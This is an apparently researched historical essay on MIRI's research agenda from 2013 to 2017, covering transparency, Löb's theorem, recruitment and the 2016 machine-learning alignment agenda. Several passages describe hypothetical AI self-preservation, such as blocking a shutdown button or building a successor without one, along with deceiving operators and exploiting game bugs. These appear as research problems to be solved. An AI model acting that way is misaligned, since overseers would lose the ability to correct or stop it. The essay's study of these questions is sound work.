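Later in the same conversation, Muehlhauser asked about methods that learn concepts in a form people can understand. Steinhardt replied that most machine learning researchers were in a sense already interested in how machines learn concepts. He added that better tools for interpreting machine learning systems would be good for safety, and that perhaps not enough people were working on them. So in January 2014 a machine learning researcher suggested to MIRI a safety project within machine learning. The summary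 includes no answer to this suggestion, and the conversation turned to whether Yudkowsky's writing was clear.

### Neural networks and transparency

At the October meeting, Yudkowsky recalled a time when people had championed neural networks because nobody understood them. Steinhardt said neural networks were still around. "They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt, astonished, told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky began to say that deep belief networks, a many-layered type then in fashion, were different. Steinhardt replied that this was just new branding.

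Yudkowsky was badly wrong about the state of the field. If he believed that neural networks had lost out to other methods, he needed no safety argument to ignore them. MIRI can hardly have made a strategic decision to avoid deep learning if its chief researcher did not know that deep learning was succeeding.

Yudkowsky thought the difference was that not understanding a network had lost its mystique, and that researchers using the newer networks looked at the units in the middle to see what categories the system was forming. He said people were now happy to have theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. So in 2013 Yudkowsky saw researchers who had become somewhat more open to understanding their own systems, rather than an opaque technology taking over AI, though he admitted that he was unsure of this.

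Yudkowsky accepted statistical learning as a component of an AI and objected chiefly to letting it control the AI's changes to itself, so his position was narrower than a general bet against opaque systems. His reason was that observation corrects an AI's false beliefs but not errors in its goals. An AI that expects objects to fall upwards will soon notice its mistake or stop working. But if an error changes a tenth of its goals, no observation will contradict the new goals, and the AI cannot use the other nine-tenths to detect the error. On this reasoning, a learned system is fairly safe if it only describes the world, but not if it can rewrite the AI's goals. He added that this applied to algorithms at their present power, and that he would worry much more about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

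Yudkowsky expected the rest of the field to neglect understanding its algorithms. He thought researchers first looked for an algorithm that worked and only then tried to understand it, and if that proved hard, they used it anyway. Steinhardt thought the two activities were more closely connected, because anyone who wants a program to work has to debug it. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the whole debate.

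MIRI could reasonably have concluded that it should find out how hard transparency was. Yudkowsky said that more work on transparency would produce a Friendly AI only if the nature of AI itself made transparency easy. He may have been right, but people could find out only by examining trained systems, and nobody at MIRI was doing that. The transcript gives no reason why MIRI should not have tried. A lack of the relevant skills would explain why it didn't, and so would Yudkowsky's low expectations.

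Steinhardt had noticed a more general difference of outlook. He thought Yudkowsky was less enthusiastic about statistics than he should be, and told him so. Yudkowsky laughed and protested that he was a Bayesian. Steinhardt replied that he found Yudkowsky's dislike of statistics confusing because Yudkowsky used probability theory a great deal. Yudkowsky answered that he liked statistics but distrusted certain guarantees. If a system had behaved well in a thousand tests, he would trust it in the next test drawn from the same source. He would not trust it after it became much more intelligent, because it would then face conditions unlike those in the tests. This argument is about safety, and accepting it requires no training in logic. It also leads directly to the problem that MIRI chose to work on.

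### The Löbian obstacle step by step

Yudkowsky made the case for proof in a 2013 forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a draft paper based on his research with Herreshoff. A self-improving AI changes itself many times, and each change could ruin everything that follows. Suppose, for illustration, that each change carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance of getting through a thousand changes unharmed is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Testing can reduce the risk of each change but never quite removes it. A valid proof adds no new risk at each step, provided that its axioms are true. Yudkowsky argued that proof was also more practical here than in most settings because the changes would at first take place inside a computer chip, which behaves far more predictably than the outside world.

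The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of proof) strong enough for basic arithmetic. Because proofs can be represented as numbers, sentences of T can describe proofs in T. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then T proves P. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L equivalent to □L → P.

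1. From the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → P).
2. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves □(L → (□L → P)).
3. T knows that it can combine a proof of an implication with a proof of its premise. Using this twice on line 2 gives □L → (□□L → □P).
4. T also knows that whatever it proves, it can prove that it proves. This gives □L → □□L.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give □L → □P.
6. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Combining this with line 5 gives □L → P.
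7. Line 6 is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. Since T can verify that proof, it also proves □L.
8. Lines 6 and 7 give P.

The argument works for any statement P. If T proved □P → P for every P, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove, for every P, that P is true if T proves it.

This stops the agent described earlier, which acts only on proof, from approving a successor that also uses T. The agent can read the successor's program and prove □P for every action the successor will take, where P is the statement that the action is safe. To conclude P, it needs □P → P, which it can prove only for actions it has already proved safe. It could try to check all of the successor's future actions one by one, but an agent able to do that would gain little from building a more intelligent successor.

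One way around this is to give the agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T+1 be T with the extra assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent using T+1 can approve a successor using T, because it trusts T's proofs. To approve a successor using T+1, it would need T+2, which adds the same assumption about T+1. Each agent can therefore approve only a successor with a weaker theory. An agent that starts with T+100 can approve a successor with T+99, and so on, until the extra assumptions run out after a hundred replacements. Starting with infinitely many does not help, because each successor must still use a theory lower in the sequence, and any such descent ends after finitely many steps.

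Each successor would also be able to prove less than the version before it, even though the AI was supposed to become more capable. For any particular number, T can prove that the number does not represent a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T+1 can easily prove that this holds for all numbers, but T cannot, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent theory of this kind can do.

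Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but acknowledged that these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They had hardly any answer for agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic AI would have to. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, although he did not show how such agents could trust their successors. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind. The obstacle therefore applies to an idealised agent that relies on certainty, and within a year of MIRI's turn to mathematics there was reason to think that it might not matter for other agents.

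### A problem that other people could work on

This is not a serious embarrassment, because Yudkowsky did not choose the problem in the belief that it had to be solved before AI could be safe. When Steinhardt assumed at the October meeting that MIRI thought any solution would have to face the obstacle, Yudkowsky corrected him. He said he cared about it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. The eventual theory of AI might avoid the obstacle, he said, or somebody might find a simple solution. But it was a definite example of something nobody knew how to do in reasoning about oneself, an area he did consider important. He found it extremely hard to separate out any part of Friendly AI that he could give to someone else, which made the obstacle very valuable.

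Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky call the problem "not a big obstacle" several times, and had always thought he meant it was a small one. Yudkowsky was baffled that he had so much trouble getting his point across. The confusion is understandable, because research organisations do not usually choose a leading problem that they think may be irrelevant to their goal.

Yudkowsky had already defended the choice in June, when he replied on the forum to a critic of the paper. The critic argued that one could model a self-improving AI in countless ways, for instance as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own strategy. Ten billion models might be as plausible as the paper's, the critic said, so work on any single one would almost certainly be wasted. Yudkowsky replied that research on a difficult question has to begin with some formal model, even a bad one, because people can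 then say exactly what is wrong with it. He compared this to chess, where knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building a chess computer, but someone who cannot explain even that much does not understand the problem. If a reader listed five important properties that the paper's agents lacked, he would consider the effort fully worthwhile.

The critic suggested waiting until it was clearer what general AI would look like and then working out how to make that kind safe. In the meantime, he recommended promoting rationality and concern for global welfare, and helping capable people who cared about these things. In this exchange, neither he nor MIRI proposed studying machine learning systems.

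Yudkowsky's answer about beginning somewhere is a good defence of formal models in general, but it does not explain why the model had to come from logic. Yudkowsky could state problems in logic, and nearly everyone at the workshops could understand them. At the October meeting, Amodei suggested that MIRI describe its problems in ordinary English and explain why they mattered, since academics are trained to turn such descriptions into precise questions. Yudkowsky did not expect that to work, because he thought MIRI would have to do 50% to 80% of the work on a problem before anybody outside would take it up. Steinhardt partly agreed, because many people will take up a problem if most of the work for a paper is already done. But if MIRI had to half-solve every problem before sharing it, it could share only the problems its own members knew how to half-solve, which in 2013 were problems in logic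 and decision theory.

Steinhardt was much more excited about a problem he had heard from Christiano than about the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI has unlimited computing power and ought to pursue somebody's goals but does not know what they are. How could it find out? Steinhardt offered to write up the case for this problem. Yudkowsky was willing to consider variations of it, but said he could not state any of them as crisply.

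Yudkowsky then proposed an open problem of his own, which was to design an AI that keeps its shutdown button as it modifies itself. Steinhardt treated this as a problem about programs and suggested that the machine could read a 0 or a 1 every thousand instructions or so, and stop whenever it read a 1. He thought software verification specialists had surely solved something similar. Yudkowsky rejected this because it left out the AI's motives. An AI whose goal is to build the highest possible stack of red blocks will build a lower one if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to block the button or to build another machine without a button. He wanted an agent that pursued its goal but had no reason to interfere with the button.

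Steinhardt eventually understood the problem and agreed that the hard version was important, but he did not think people should work on it yet because it depended on several other problems that had to be solved first. Yudkowsky suspected his real objection was that the problem was not crisp enough, which Steinhardt denied. Steinhardt had also warned that talk of "rational agents" assumed a good deal about what an AI would look like, and said he thought classical decision theory was a bad framework for AI. Yudkowsky answered that these were very mainstream assumptions.

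## Who was recruited from 2013 to 2017, and the charge that the problems suited them

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser defended this ratio by saying that good administrators were easier to find than people who could work on Friendly AI. He expected to hire two more researchers in the first half of 2014. In a group that small, each new researcher could change what MIRI worked on.

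### From the reading list to a job

The usual route into research at MIRI began with mathematics. In March 2013, MIRI published a page called "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers". Only about a dozen people wrote to MIRI about it that year, but it had more visitors than the donation page. Some supporters routinely sent clever young acquaintances to it. In June, MIRI began taking applications for its research workshops, which also served as job trials. When MIRI advertised for "math researchers" in February 2014, it asked applicants to apply for a workshop rather than directly for the position.

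By the end of 2013, MIRI had received 227 serious applications. It had judged 60 of them promising, about a third of those it had finished processing, and was still processing 47. Of the 60 promising applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year. About half of those 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI, so the application form brought in about a dozen promising newcomers in roughly six months. Thirty-five researchers filled the 55 places at the year's five workshops, so MIRI could watch some of them work more than once. It expected to hire two of the 35.

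MIRI counted an application as serious unless it was spam or came from someone "clearly incapable of math research". A machine learning researcher could easily have passed this test, but it does indicate that MIRI was looking for mathematical ability. Fifteen of the 35 participants had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one in philosophy and computer science jointly. Muehlhauser did not record how many had worked on machine learning, though some of the computer scientists may have.

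Nearly all the participants were under thirty. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know more of the related results and formal tools and write better for academic journals. He did not mention wanting people from other fields. He had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that researchers could present many of the problems as ordinary questions in fields such as AI safety engineering, philosophy, mathematical logic, theoretical computer science or economics, but he did not list machine learning.

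He also reported that the researchers he most wanted to work with often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough or not clear enough. His example was his conversation with Steinhardt, who worked in machine learning, so the demand for precision did not come only from mathematicians.

### How the workshops selected problems

The first workshop of 2013, in April, lasted three weeks and had twelve participants, only five of whom stayed throughout. They tried as many open problems as they could, so that MIRI could quickly learn which problems were most tractable and which researchers were most likely to contribute. The most progress came from Christiano's way around Tarski's theorem, Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle, and Patrick LaVictoire's framework for "robust cooperation".

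All three depend on mathematical logic. Robust cooperation concerns programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose that two programs each cooperate exactly when they can prove that the other will. Both will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. This reasoning can be carried out in the formal theory that the programs use, so the theory proves □P → P, where □P means that P is provable. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves P. The same theorem stops an agent from trusting its successor, so someone who had learned it for one problem could use it on the other.

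Later workshops lasted only a week each and had narrower subjects. The July, November and December workshops dealt with logical omniscience (the unrealistic assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs) and with agents that reason about themselves. The September workshop was about decision theory and built on LaVictoire's framework.

MIRI was choosing its problems and its people at the same time, and using each to judge the other. This was a sensible way to begin, but a workshop cannot show whether a problem is intractable or merely unsuited to the people attending. Twelve people who had never trained a neural network would have made little progress on a problem about trained networks. Somebody on LessWrong asked what the Friendly AI work had taught MIRI about strategy, and was told that it had taught very little so far. MIRI still hoped to learn, among other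 things, what kinds of researchers it needed, but the workshops could answer that only for the kinds who attended.

Once MIRI advertised the problems that had gone well, it would tend to attract people who were good at those problems, and their progress would make the problems look even more tractable. This could happen without anyone rationalising, as long as MIRI judged tractability by what the people available could solve.

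### The researchers MIRI hired

MIRI's *Our Team*, as it stood in December 2024, describes six people who worked on agent foundations or wrote its agenda. The table shows what MIRI published about their backgrounds. The last column gives joining dates for the two people whose dates MIRI published, and the earliest dated work or workshop for the others.

| Researcher | Training | Work before MIRI | Machine learning experience | Earliest date |
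|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | Bachelor's degree in mathematics, Vienna | Not given | None mentioned | Joined in 2014 |
| Nate Soares | Not given | Software engineer at Google | None mentioned | Workshop in 2013, agenda in 2014 |
| Scott Garrabrant | Doctorate in mathematics, University of California, Los Angeles | Research in combinatorics | None mentioned | *Logical Induction*, 2016 |
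| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics, Waterloo, with research in logic | Automatic construction of deep learning models at Google | Yes | Not given |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Bachelor's degree in mathematics, Chicago; on leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley | Collaborated on *Logical Induction* | None mentioned | Joined in June 2017 |
| Abram Demski | Studying for a doctorate in computer science, University of Southern California | Research on cognitive architectures and artificial general intelligence | Unclear | Workshop in July 2013 |

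Four of the six trained as mathematicians, and at least one had worked on machine learning. Demski researched AI, but MIRI does not say what methods he used. The two research associates on the same page, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy, also have degrees in mathematics.

These figures cover only some of the people hired from 2013 to 2017. MIRI calls its list non-exhaustive, and it leaves out Jessica Taylor, who worked on the AAMLS agenda. It also includes only people who were still there in 2024. If researchers who preferred machine learning were more likely to leave, the list would make the earlier staff look more mathematical than they were. Still, the emphasis on mathematics matches the figures for the 2013 workshops, which MIRI compiled at the time.

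Eisenstat's case fits badly with the simplest version of the skills explanation, that MIRI's researchers avoided machine learning because they couldn't do it. He had worked on deep learning at one of the companies best known for it, yet at MIRI he worked on logical uncertainty and decision theory. However, he had also done research in mathematical logic, so MIRI may have wanted him for his logic and he may have preferred it. When someone is good at both subjects, comparative advantage no longer decides between them, and the choice depends on which seems more useful or which the person likes more. We can't tell from his case which of these it was.

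Soares learned the mathematics in order to work on the problems, which is the opposite of what the skills explanation predicts. He didn't already know enough to attend a workshop, so he studied several textbooks from MIRI's list, and he attended a workshop in 2013, within about nine months of the list's publication. By the following year he was the lead author of MIRI's technical agenda. He can hardly have been drawn to the agenda because he was already trained for it, although he may have discovered that he liked mathematics.

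His case also weakens a defence of MIRI based on comparative advantage, because it suggests that MIRI's researchers didn't have to treat their skills as fixed. If a good programmer could learn enough logic in less than a year to join the research, a good mathematician could probably have learned a useful amount of machine learning in a similar time. MIRI published a reading list for programmers who wanted to become mathematicians, but its recruitment pages from this time have no equivalent for mathematicians who wanted to learn machine learning.

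The mathematicians succeeded at some of what MIRI hired them to do. *Logical Induction* (2016), whose primary author was Garrabrant, gave a very general method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. A MIRI representative answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum called it serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five large problems MIRI had set itself, and said MIRI's strategy had not changed much in the previous year. By its own standards, then, MIRI had little reason to think it had recruited the wrong people.

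### Four criteria for choosing a problem

In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein said they chose only problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused, and unsafe to leave to AI systems themselves. The 2015 essay gave a similar list but did not treat focus as a separate criterion. These criteria are the closest thing to a published test that MIRI applied to possible research, and only some of them favour mathematicians.

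They called a problem tractable if it was concrete and people could make progress on it immediately. They argued that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system could hardly begin before there was a working design for one, so they looked for problems that almost any advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

They said designers would need two kinds of understanding. The first is a precise account of the problem the system is supposed to solve. The second is an account of why a particular practical system can be expected to solve it, which has to wait until such a system exists. They illustrated the point with chess, as Yudkowsky had in 2013. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position on the board, unlike a step in a calculation, does not determine what comes next. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal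 solution that examines the whole tree of possible moves and replies and works backwards from the end.

Dividing the task in this way is a reason to postpone the study of practical systems, not to dismiss it, and the argument does not depend on the training of the people making it. But it does lead to work that suits mathematicians. One of the agenda's problems, called naturalised induction, starts from a model of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which an agent receives one bit at a time and must predict the next. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The model places the agent outside the environment, but a real AI runs on a machine that is part of the world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein asked which worlds those are, what should count as a simple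 one, and how to score the agent's performance. Answering these questions requires definitions and proofs, which no experiment on a current learning system would supply.

Soares and Fallenstein described three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, making one that tolerates its programmers' mistakes, and specifying good goals. They gave four of their six topics to reliability, because it had produced the largest number of tractable questions. They gave only one to teaching a machine what to value, although they called a solution vital. Their judgement of tractability is hard to separate from the people who made it, because by the time they wrote the agenda, MIRI had spent a year testing which problems were tractable in workshops full of logicians and theorists.

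The requirement that a problem be uncrowded better supports the strategy explanation. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification, which means proving that a program does what its designers intended, absolutely crucial to very reliable software. They left it out chiefly because many people were already studying it. Verification is an application of logic, and Fallenstein worked on self-reference in theorem-proving systems. If MIRI had chosen problems only to suit its staff, verification would have been an obvious choice, and probably an easier one to explain to universities.

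The same requirement would exclude most machine learning research, which was very crowded by 2014, but not research on making learned systems safe. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that little effort was going into aligning superintelligent systems compared with making AI more capable. They might have replied that ordinary AI researchers would study the opacity of their own systems anyway, but Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that perhaps not enough people were doing so.

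A focused problem is one whose solution helps people build aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent ones. This criterion gives a safety organisation a sound reason to avoid much of machine learning, since better learning algorithms mostly make AI more capable. But it is also hard for agent foundations to meet, because a theory of how to reason well might help anyone build a machine that reasons. Yudkowsky had worried about this in October 2013, when he said most of the work on Friendly AI would be building the AI itself.

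The last criterion is whether people could leave a problem to a capable machine. Soares and Fallenstein thought that an automated engineer could contribute to computer vision or language processing even if it were poor at both to begin with, and that most agents would have their own reasons to improve these abilities. By contrast, nobody could safely ask an AI to remove its own incentive to deceive its programmers, because it might deceive them about the result. They also argued that people need theory to make clear requests of a machine. Someone who understands probability theory can ask for better approximations to it, but without such a theory, a request for "good ways" to change one's mind is unclear.

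This argument also favours theory for safety reasons, not because of anyone's training. The researchers' abilities influenced the agenda most through tractability, one of the four criteria. A group with different abilities could have chosen some safety problems in machine learning under the other three.

### The charge on LessWrong

On LessWrong in 2014 and 2015, critics extended Steinhardt's doubt about mathematicians to the whole agenda. One wrote that artificial intelligence was the academic field most conspicuously missing from MIRI's work. He found it concerning that an institute for machine intelligence had adopted an agenda that did not include AI researchers.

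Another critic suggested that the skills of MIRI's recruits may have determined the problems it worked on. He thought MIRI was not very interested in people proficient in practical computer science or AI, and that this might explain why it spent so much time on the mathematics of AIXI, an idealised agent that would need unlimited computing power.

The dates do not support the charge that MIRI devised its problems to suit the mathematicians it recruited from 2013 to 2017, because it already had many of the problems by then. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky produced early versions of many of them between 2003 and 2009, partly with Marcello Herreshoff, and the two worked on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009. Yudkowsky's decision theory dates from about 2005. The recruits may still have affected which of his problems MIRI pursued and for how long, and the 2013 workshops give some support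 to this weaker charge.

MIRI's defenders on the forum disputed the description of its people. One said that those who worked for and with MIRI had a good mix of backgrounds in mathematics, computer science and philosophy, and that by "mathematics" MIRI meant precision in general. In a separate discussion, a commenter said the agenda mostly required computer science with an unusually strong emphasis on logic. He thought a mathematician would not recognise much of it as mathematical research, and that it was closer to fields such as program analysis. He expected the agenda to broaden, and mentioned a recent proposal to model the stability of goals in a machine learning system, for which MIRI would need people who knew more about ordinary AI. He therefore thought that the skills MIRI looked for would follow from its problems.

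They also defended unlimited computing power as a simplification, much as MIRI did in its 2015 essay. The critic replied that the best existing AI systems were not reduced versions of infinite ones, so work on AIXI might not lead towards them. He imagined somebody with a dangerous AI asking MIRI for safety features, and MIRI apologising that it had none compatible with a finite system. His opponents asked what he would do instead and said there seemed to be no plausible alternative, though he had already suggested work relevant to systems that existed or would exist soon.

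### Whether MIRI could have hired machine learning researchers

One commenter answered the charge differently, suspecting that the people who could help most, in machine learning, statistics and computer science, were so valuable to industry that a nonprofit could not afford them. If so, MIRI might have wanted machine learning researchers and failed to hire them, and neither strategy nor skills would explain their absence.

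Cost was a difficulty, but it doesn't fully explain whom MIRI recruited. Soares and Eisenstat had both worked at Google before MIRI, so people with other options did sometimes join. In February 2014 MIRI advertised for mathematicians, a grants manager, a science writer and an executive assistant, but not for machine learning researchers. If it had wanted them but expected to be outbid, it could still have advertised for them.

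There were also ways to obtain such research without paying salaries. A commenter on *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, was distributing a grant from Elon Musk to many kinds of AI safety research. The commenter thought this could involve more of the existing AI community. MIRI did not have Musk's money, but it could have written up some problems for machine learning researchers as it did for logicians.

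One commenter who defended MIRI understood that it had started with a set of problems that seemed about equally important, then asked which of them outsiders could best help with. He denied that MIRI had taken up uninteresting problems just because mathematicians would like them. If he was right, MIRI chose logic partly for tactical reasons, and it thought mathematicians would be the easiest outsiders to recruit because it knew them best and shared their technical language.

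The commenter warned that he had not been there and called his account a mixture of hearsay and informed speculation, but it agrees with better evidence. MIRI's 2013 strategy included the hope that precisely stated mathematics would attract academics, and Yudkowsky said that year that he valued the Löbian obstacle because other people could work on it. But neither shows that the problems MIRI set aside were equally important, or that MIRI had considered any problems in machine learning.

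Critics doubted that MIRI had studied existing AI research. In the comments on *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, the post's author wrote that, as far as he knew, MIRI had never released a review of existing designs for general AI. He thought that if MIRI believed most of them were unsafe, it was up to MIRI to support that claim. Another commenter found it amazing that MIRI had not begun by finding out what AI researchers were doing. These critics may have missed something, but the absence of such a review would matter, because a group that rejects a field for strategic reasons would normally want to know what is in it.

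As an alternative, the author proposed experiments on how agents form their models of the world, how they represent their goals, and how well people could confine them. He compared this to the study of asteroids, whose danger people had investigated by building telescopes, sending out probes and firing projectiles at samples. Some of the work he proposed would now count as research on opacity. A reader replied that MIRI seemed to consider most possible designs unsafe, so an organisation with limited resources could reasonably develop the safety theory first. The reader also warned of the streetlight effect, in which people study what is easiest to test instead of what matters. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to mathematicians who study what is easiest to prove.

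Another critic wanted MIRI to build an ordinary general AI and study it. The reply was that this would bring dangerous AI closer and encourage others to race, and that nobody could be sure of containing a system whose abilities they could measure only roughly. It might also teach MIRI little about safe designs, just as studying one kind of animal tells you only so much about keeping another. These reasons are strategic, and people can accept them without being mathematicians. However, they are reasons against building a general AI, and have much less force against examining the weak neural networks that other people had already built.

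In the same discussions, one commenter pointed out that MIRI had begun its work long before anyone could experiment on systems close to human ability. He thought the case for experiments was growing stronger as such systems came nearer. On this view, avoiding machine learning could have been a good strategy in 2005 and a poor one in 2015, even if MIRI's stated reasons stayed the same.

### What AI researchers made of the agenda

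One of MIRI's defenders had predicted that turning intuitive problems into mathematics would make it much easier to get AI researchers and other computer scientists talking about them. But in 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote that MIRI's research on highly reliable agents had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising.

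His evidence included a review in which seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers assessed five of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy very tentatively concluded from the review that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, although some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could have significant value if MIRI pursued them effectively. Dewey thought that reviewers misunderstanding an unfamiliar style could explain only part of this result, because they generally described the papers accurately and some found one of Fallenstein's papers novel and impressive.

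He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and that few professional philosophers had taken it up because of social dynamics and poor communication. AI researchers could have overlooked the rest of the agenda for the same reasons. But he had the opinions of a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory, and he had nothing comparable for the work on reliable agents.

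AI researchers did take up other parts of MIRI's agenda. Dewey noted that people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, were publishing on how to specify values and how to make systems tolerate errors. Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. Soares and Fallenstein had given each of these two challenges one topic. Researchers with different training evidently found them tractable enough to work on, which suggests that MIRI's judgement of tractability had depended on the training of the people making it.

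MIRI could reasonably have answered that it wanted this division of labour. Its agenda was supposed to concentrate on problems that others would neglect, so AI researchers' lack of interest was also a reason for MIRI to continue. Dewey accepted part of this argument. He thought the work on reliable agents was much more likely to be neglected than other alignment research, and this was one of his reasons for wanting somebody to fund at least some of that work.

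Soares replied to Dewey on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a comment collected in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* (So8res is his username). He rejected any suggestion that predictions about how AI might go wrong were unimportant to MIRI's choice of research. He also thought that a good theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty could eventually help machine learning, as Bayesian justifications already did. Very few of the people building machine learning systems in 2017 were waiting for such a theory, but Soares expected it to come first and its use in those systems to follow.

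## The machine learning agenda of 2016 and why it stalled

In 2016, MIRI moved some of its existing researchers to machine learning problems, which is the closest thing to a test of the two explanations. If they had avoided the subject only because they judged other work more useful, they should have been able to take it up once they changed their minds. If their training or tastes had kept them away, they would probably have struggled with it or drifted back to mathematics.

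Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed the agenda and described its history in a 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. Around March 2016, she began to think that AI safety researchers should spend more time thinking about machine learning. At about the same time, some other researchers began to expect advanced AI sooner. She talked to Yudkowsky, Soares and Paul Christiano, and drew up a list of problems. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its team, would spend most of their time on these problems for at least a year.

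MIRI's stated reason was recent progress in deep learning, which suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful and general. MIRI therefore wanted to know what would follow if similar methods produced general AI. It also expected AI researchers to see the connection with their own work more easily than they had with logical uncertainty, which would make collaboration easier.

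The decision to adopt the agenda favours the strategy explanation, because MIRI was responding to evidence and used the staff it already had. In October 2013, Yudkowsky believed that neural networks had lost out to other methods. By 2016, he was contributing ideas to the agenda, which MIRI had adopted because neural networks were doing so well.

### Eight problems and how to study them

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, presented the full agenda that summer. It described eight problems, listed below with examples adapted from the paper and the May announcement.

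| Problem | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training data leave a new case undecided | It has seen tanks only on cloudy days and must classify one on a sunny day |
| Robust human imitation | Do a difficult task as a person would | It answers questions the way a particular person would |
| Informed oversight | Help a person to judge its work | It writes a story and reports which books it copied |
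| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue a goal in the world, not in its sensor readings | It puts a sandwich in the room, not a picture of one in front of the camera |
| Conservative concepts | Avoid strange cases that technically qualify | It makes burritos of ordinary size, although tiny ones are cheaper |
| Impact measures | Avoid large side effects | It builds a house without taking materials from the neighbours' houses |
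| Mild optimization | Stop when it has done well enough | It makes 1,000 paperclips without using every resource it has to make certain of the number |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources | It does not try to prevent them from switching it off |

The problems are about learning systems, but MIRI planned to study them mainly through mathematics. In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) described the goal as "formal models and theoretical tools". Taylor and colleagues wanted strong guarantees, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They rejected methods that worked on existing systems but would predictably fail on much more capable ones. They contrasted their list with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", another 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt,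 Christiano and others, who wanted to study safety problems empirically in modern machine learning systems.

Taylor and colleagues did suggest some experiments. One was to build environments like old Atari games, with bugs that a very clever player could exploit, and see which learning methods scored well without exploiting them. Researchers had been training neural networks on Atari games since 2013, so this was feasible. But Taylor mentioned no experiments in a later summary of the agenda's progress.

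Some years later, a MIRI employee denied that the agenda had been about "prosaic" AI, Christiano's term for general AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The employee thought the agenda was based on the assumption that aligning an advanced system would take deep new insights, even if the system was developed from current methods. So MIRI's researchers had changed their subject much more than their way of working, which makes the experiment less informative than it seems.

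### Inductive ambiguity, with an example

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the first problem with a well-known parable about an army's neural network. The network seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, but in its training pictures all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and it had learned to detect brightness. The researchers wanted a classifier that would identify this gap in its data and refer it to a person.

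For a smaller version with invented data, suppose a classifier has eight photographs. Four show a tank on a dark day and four show an empty field on a bright day. It considers four rules for when to answer "tank":

| Rule | The eight photographs | Tank on a bright day | Empty field on a dark day |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a tank shape | All correct | Tank | No tank |
| The picture is dark | All correct | No tank | Tank |
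| Tank shape and dark | All correct | No tank | No tank |
| Tank shape or dark | All correct | Tank | Tank |

All four rules fit the training data. When the classifier is shown a tank on a bright day, the rules disagree, so it requests a label from a person. The label, "tank", eliminates the second and third rules. The remaining two disagree about an empty field on a dark day, so it requests another label, and "no tank" eliminates the fourth rule. With only the first rule left, the classifier needs no more labels. Each label eliminates at least one rule, so a classifier with *n* rules requests at most *n* − 1 labels. It makes no mistakes, provided that one of its rules is correct.

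This is a simple case of "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. Taylor explained a more general form in a talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. In that form, the right answer is a probability, such as the chance that a person would call a picture a cat. The learner loses if its answer is wrong by more than a set amount, but it can decline to answer and then see how a person labels the picture. The goal is to avoid losing without declining too often. The learner can achieve this with high probability if there are only a few possible rules, or if the rules are linear and have few dimensions.

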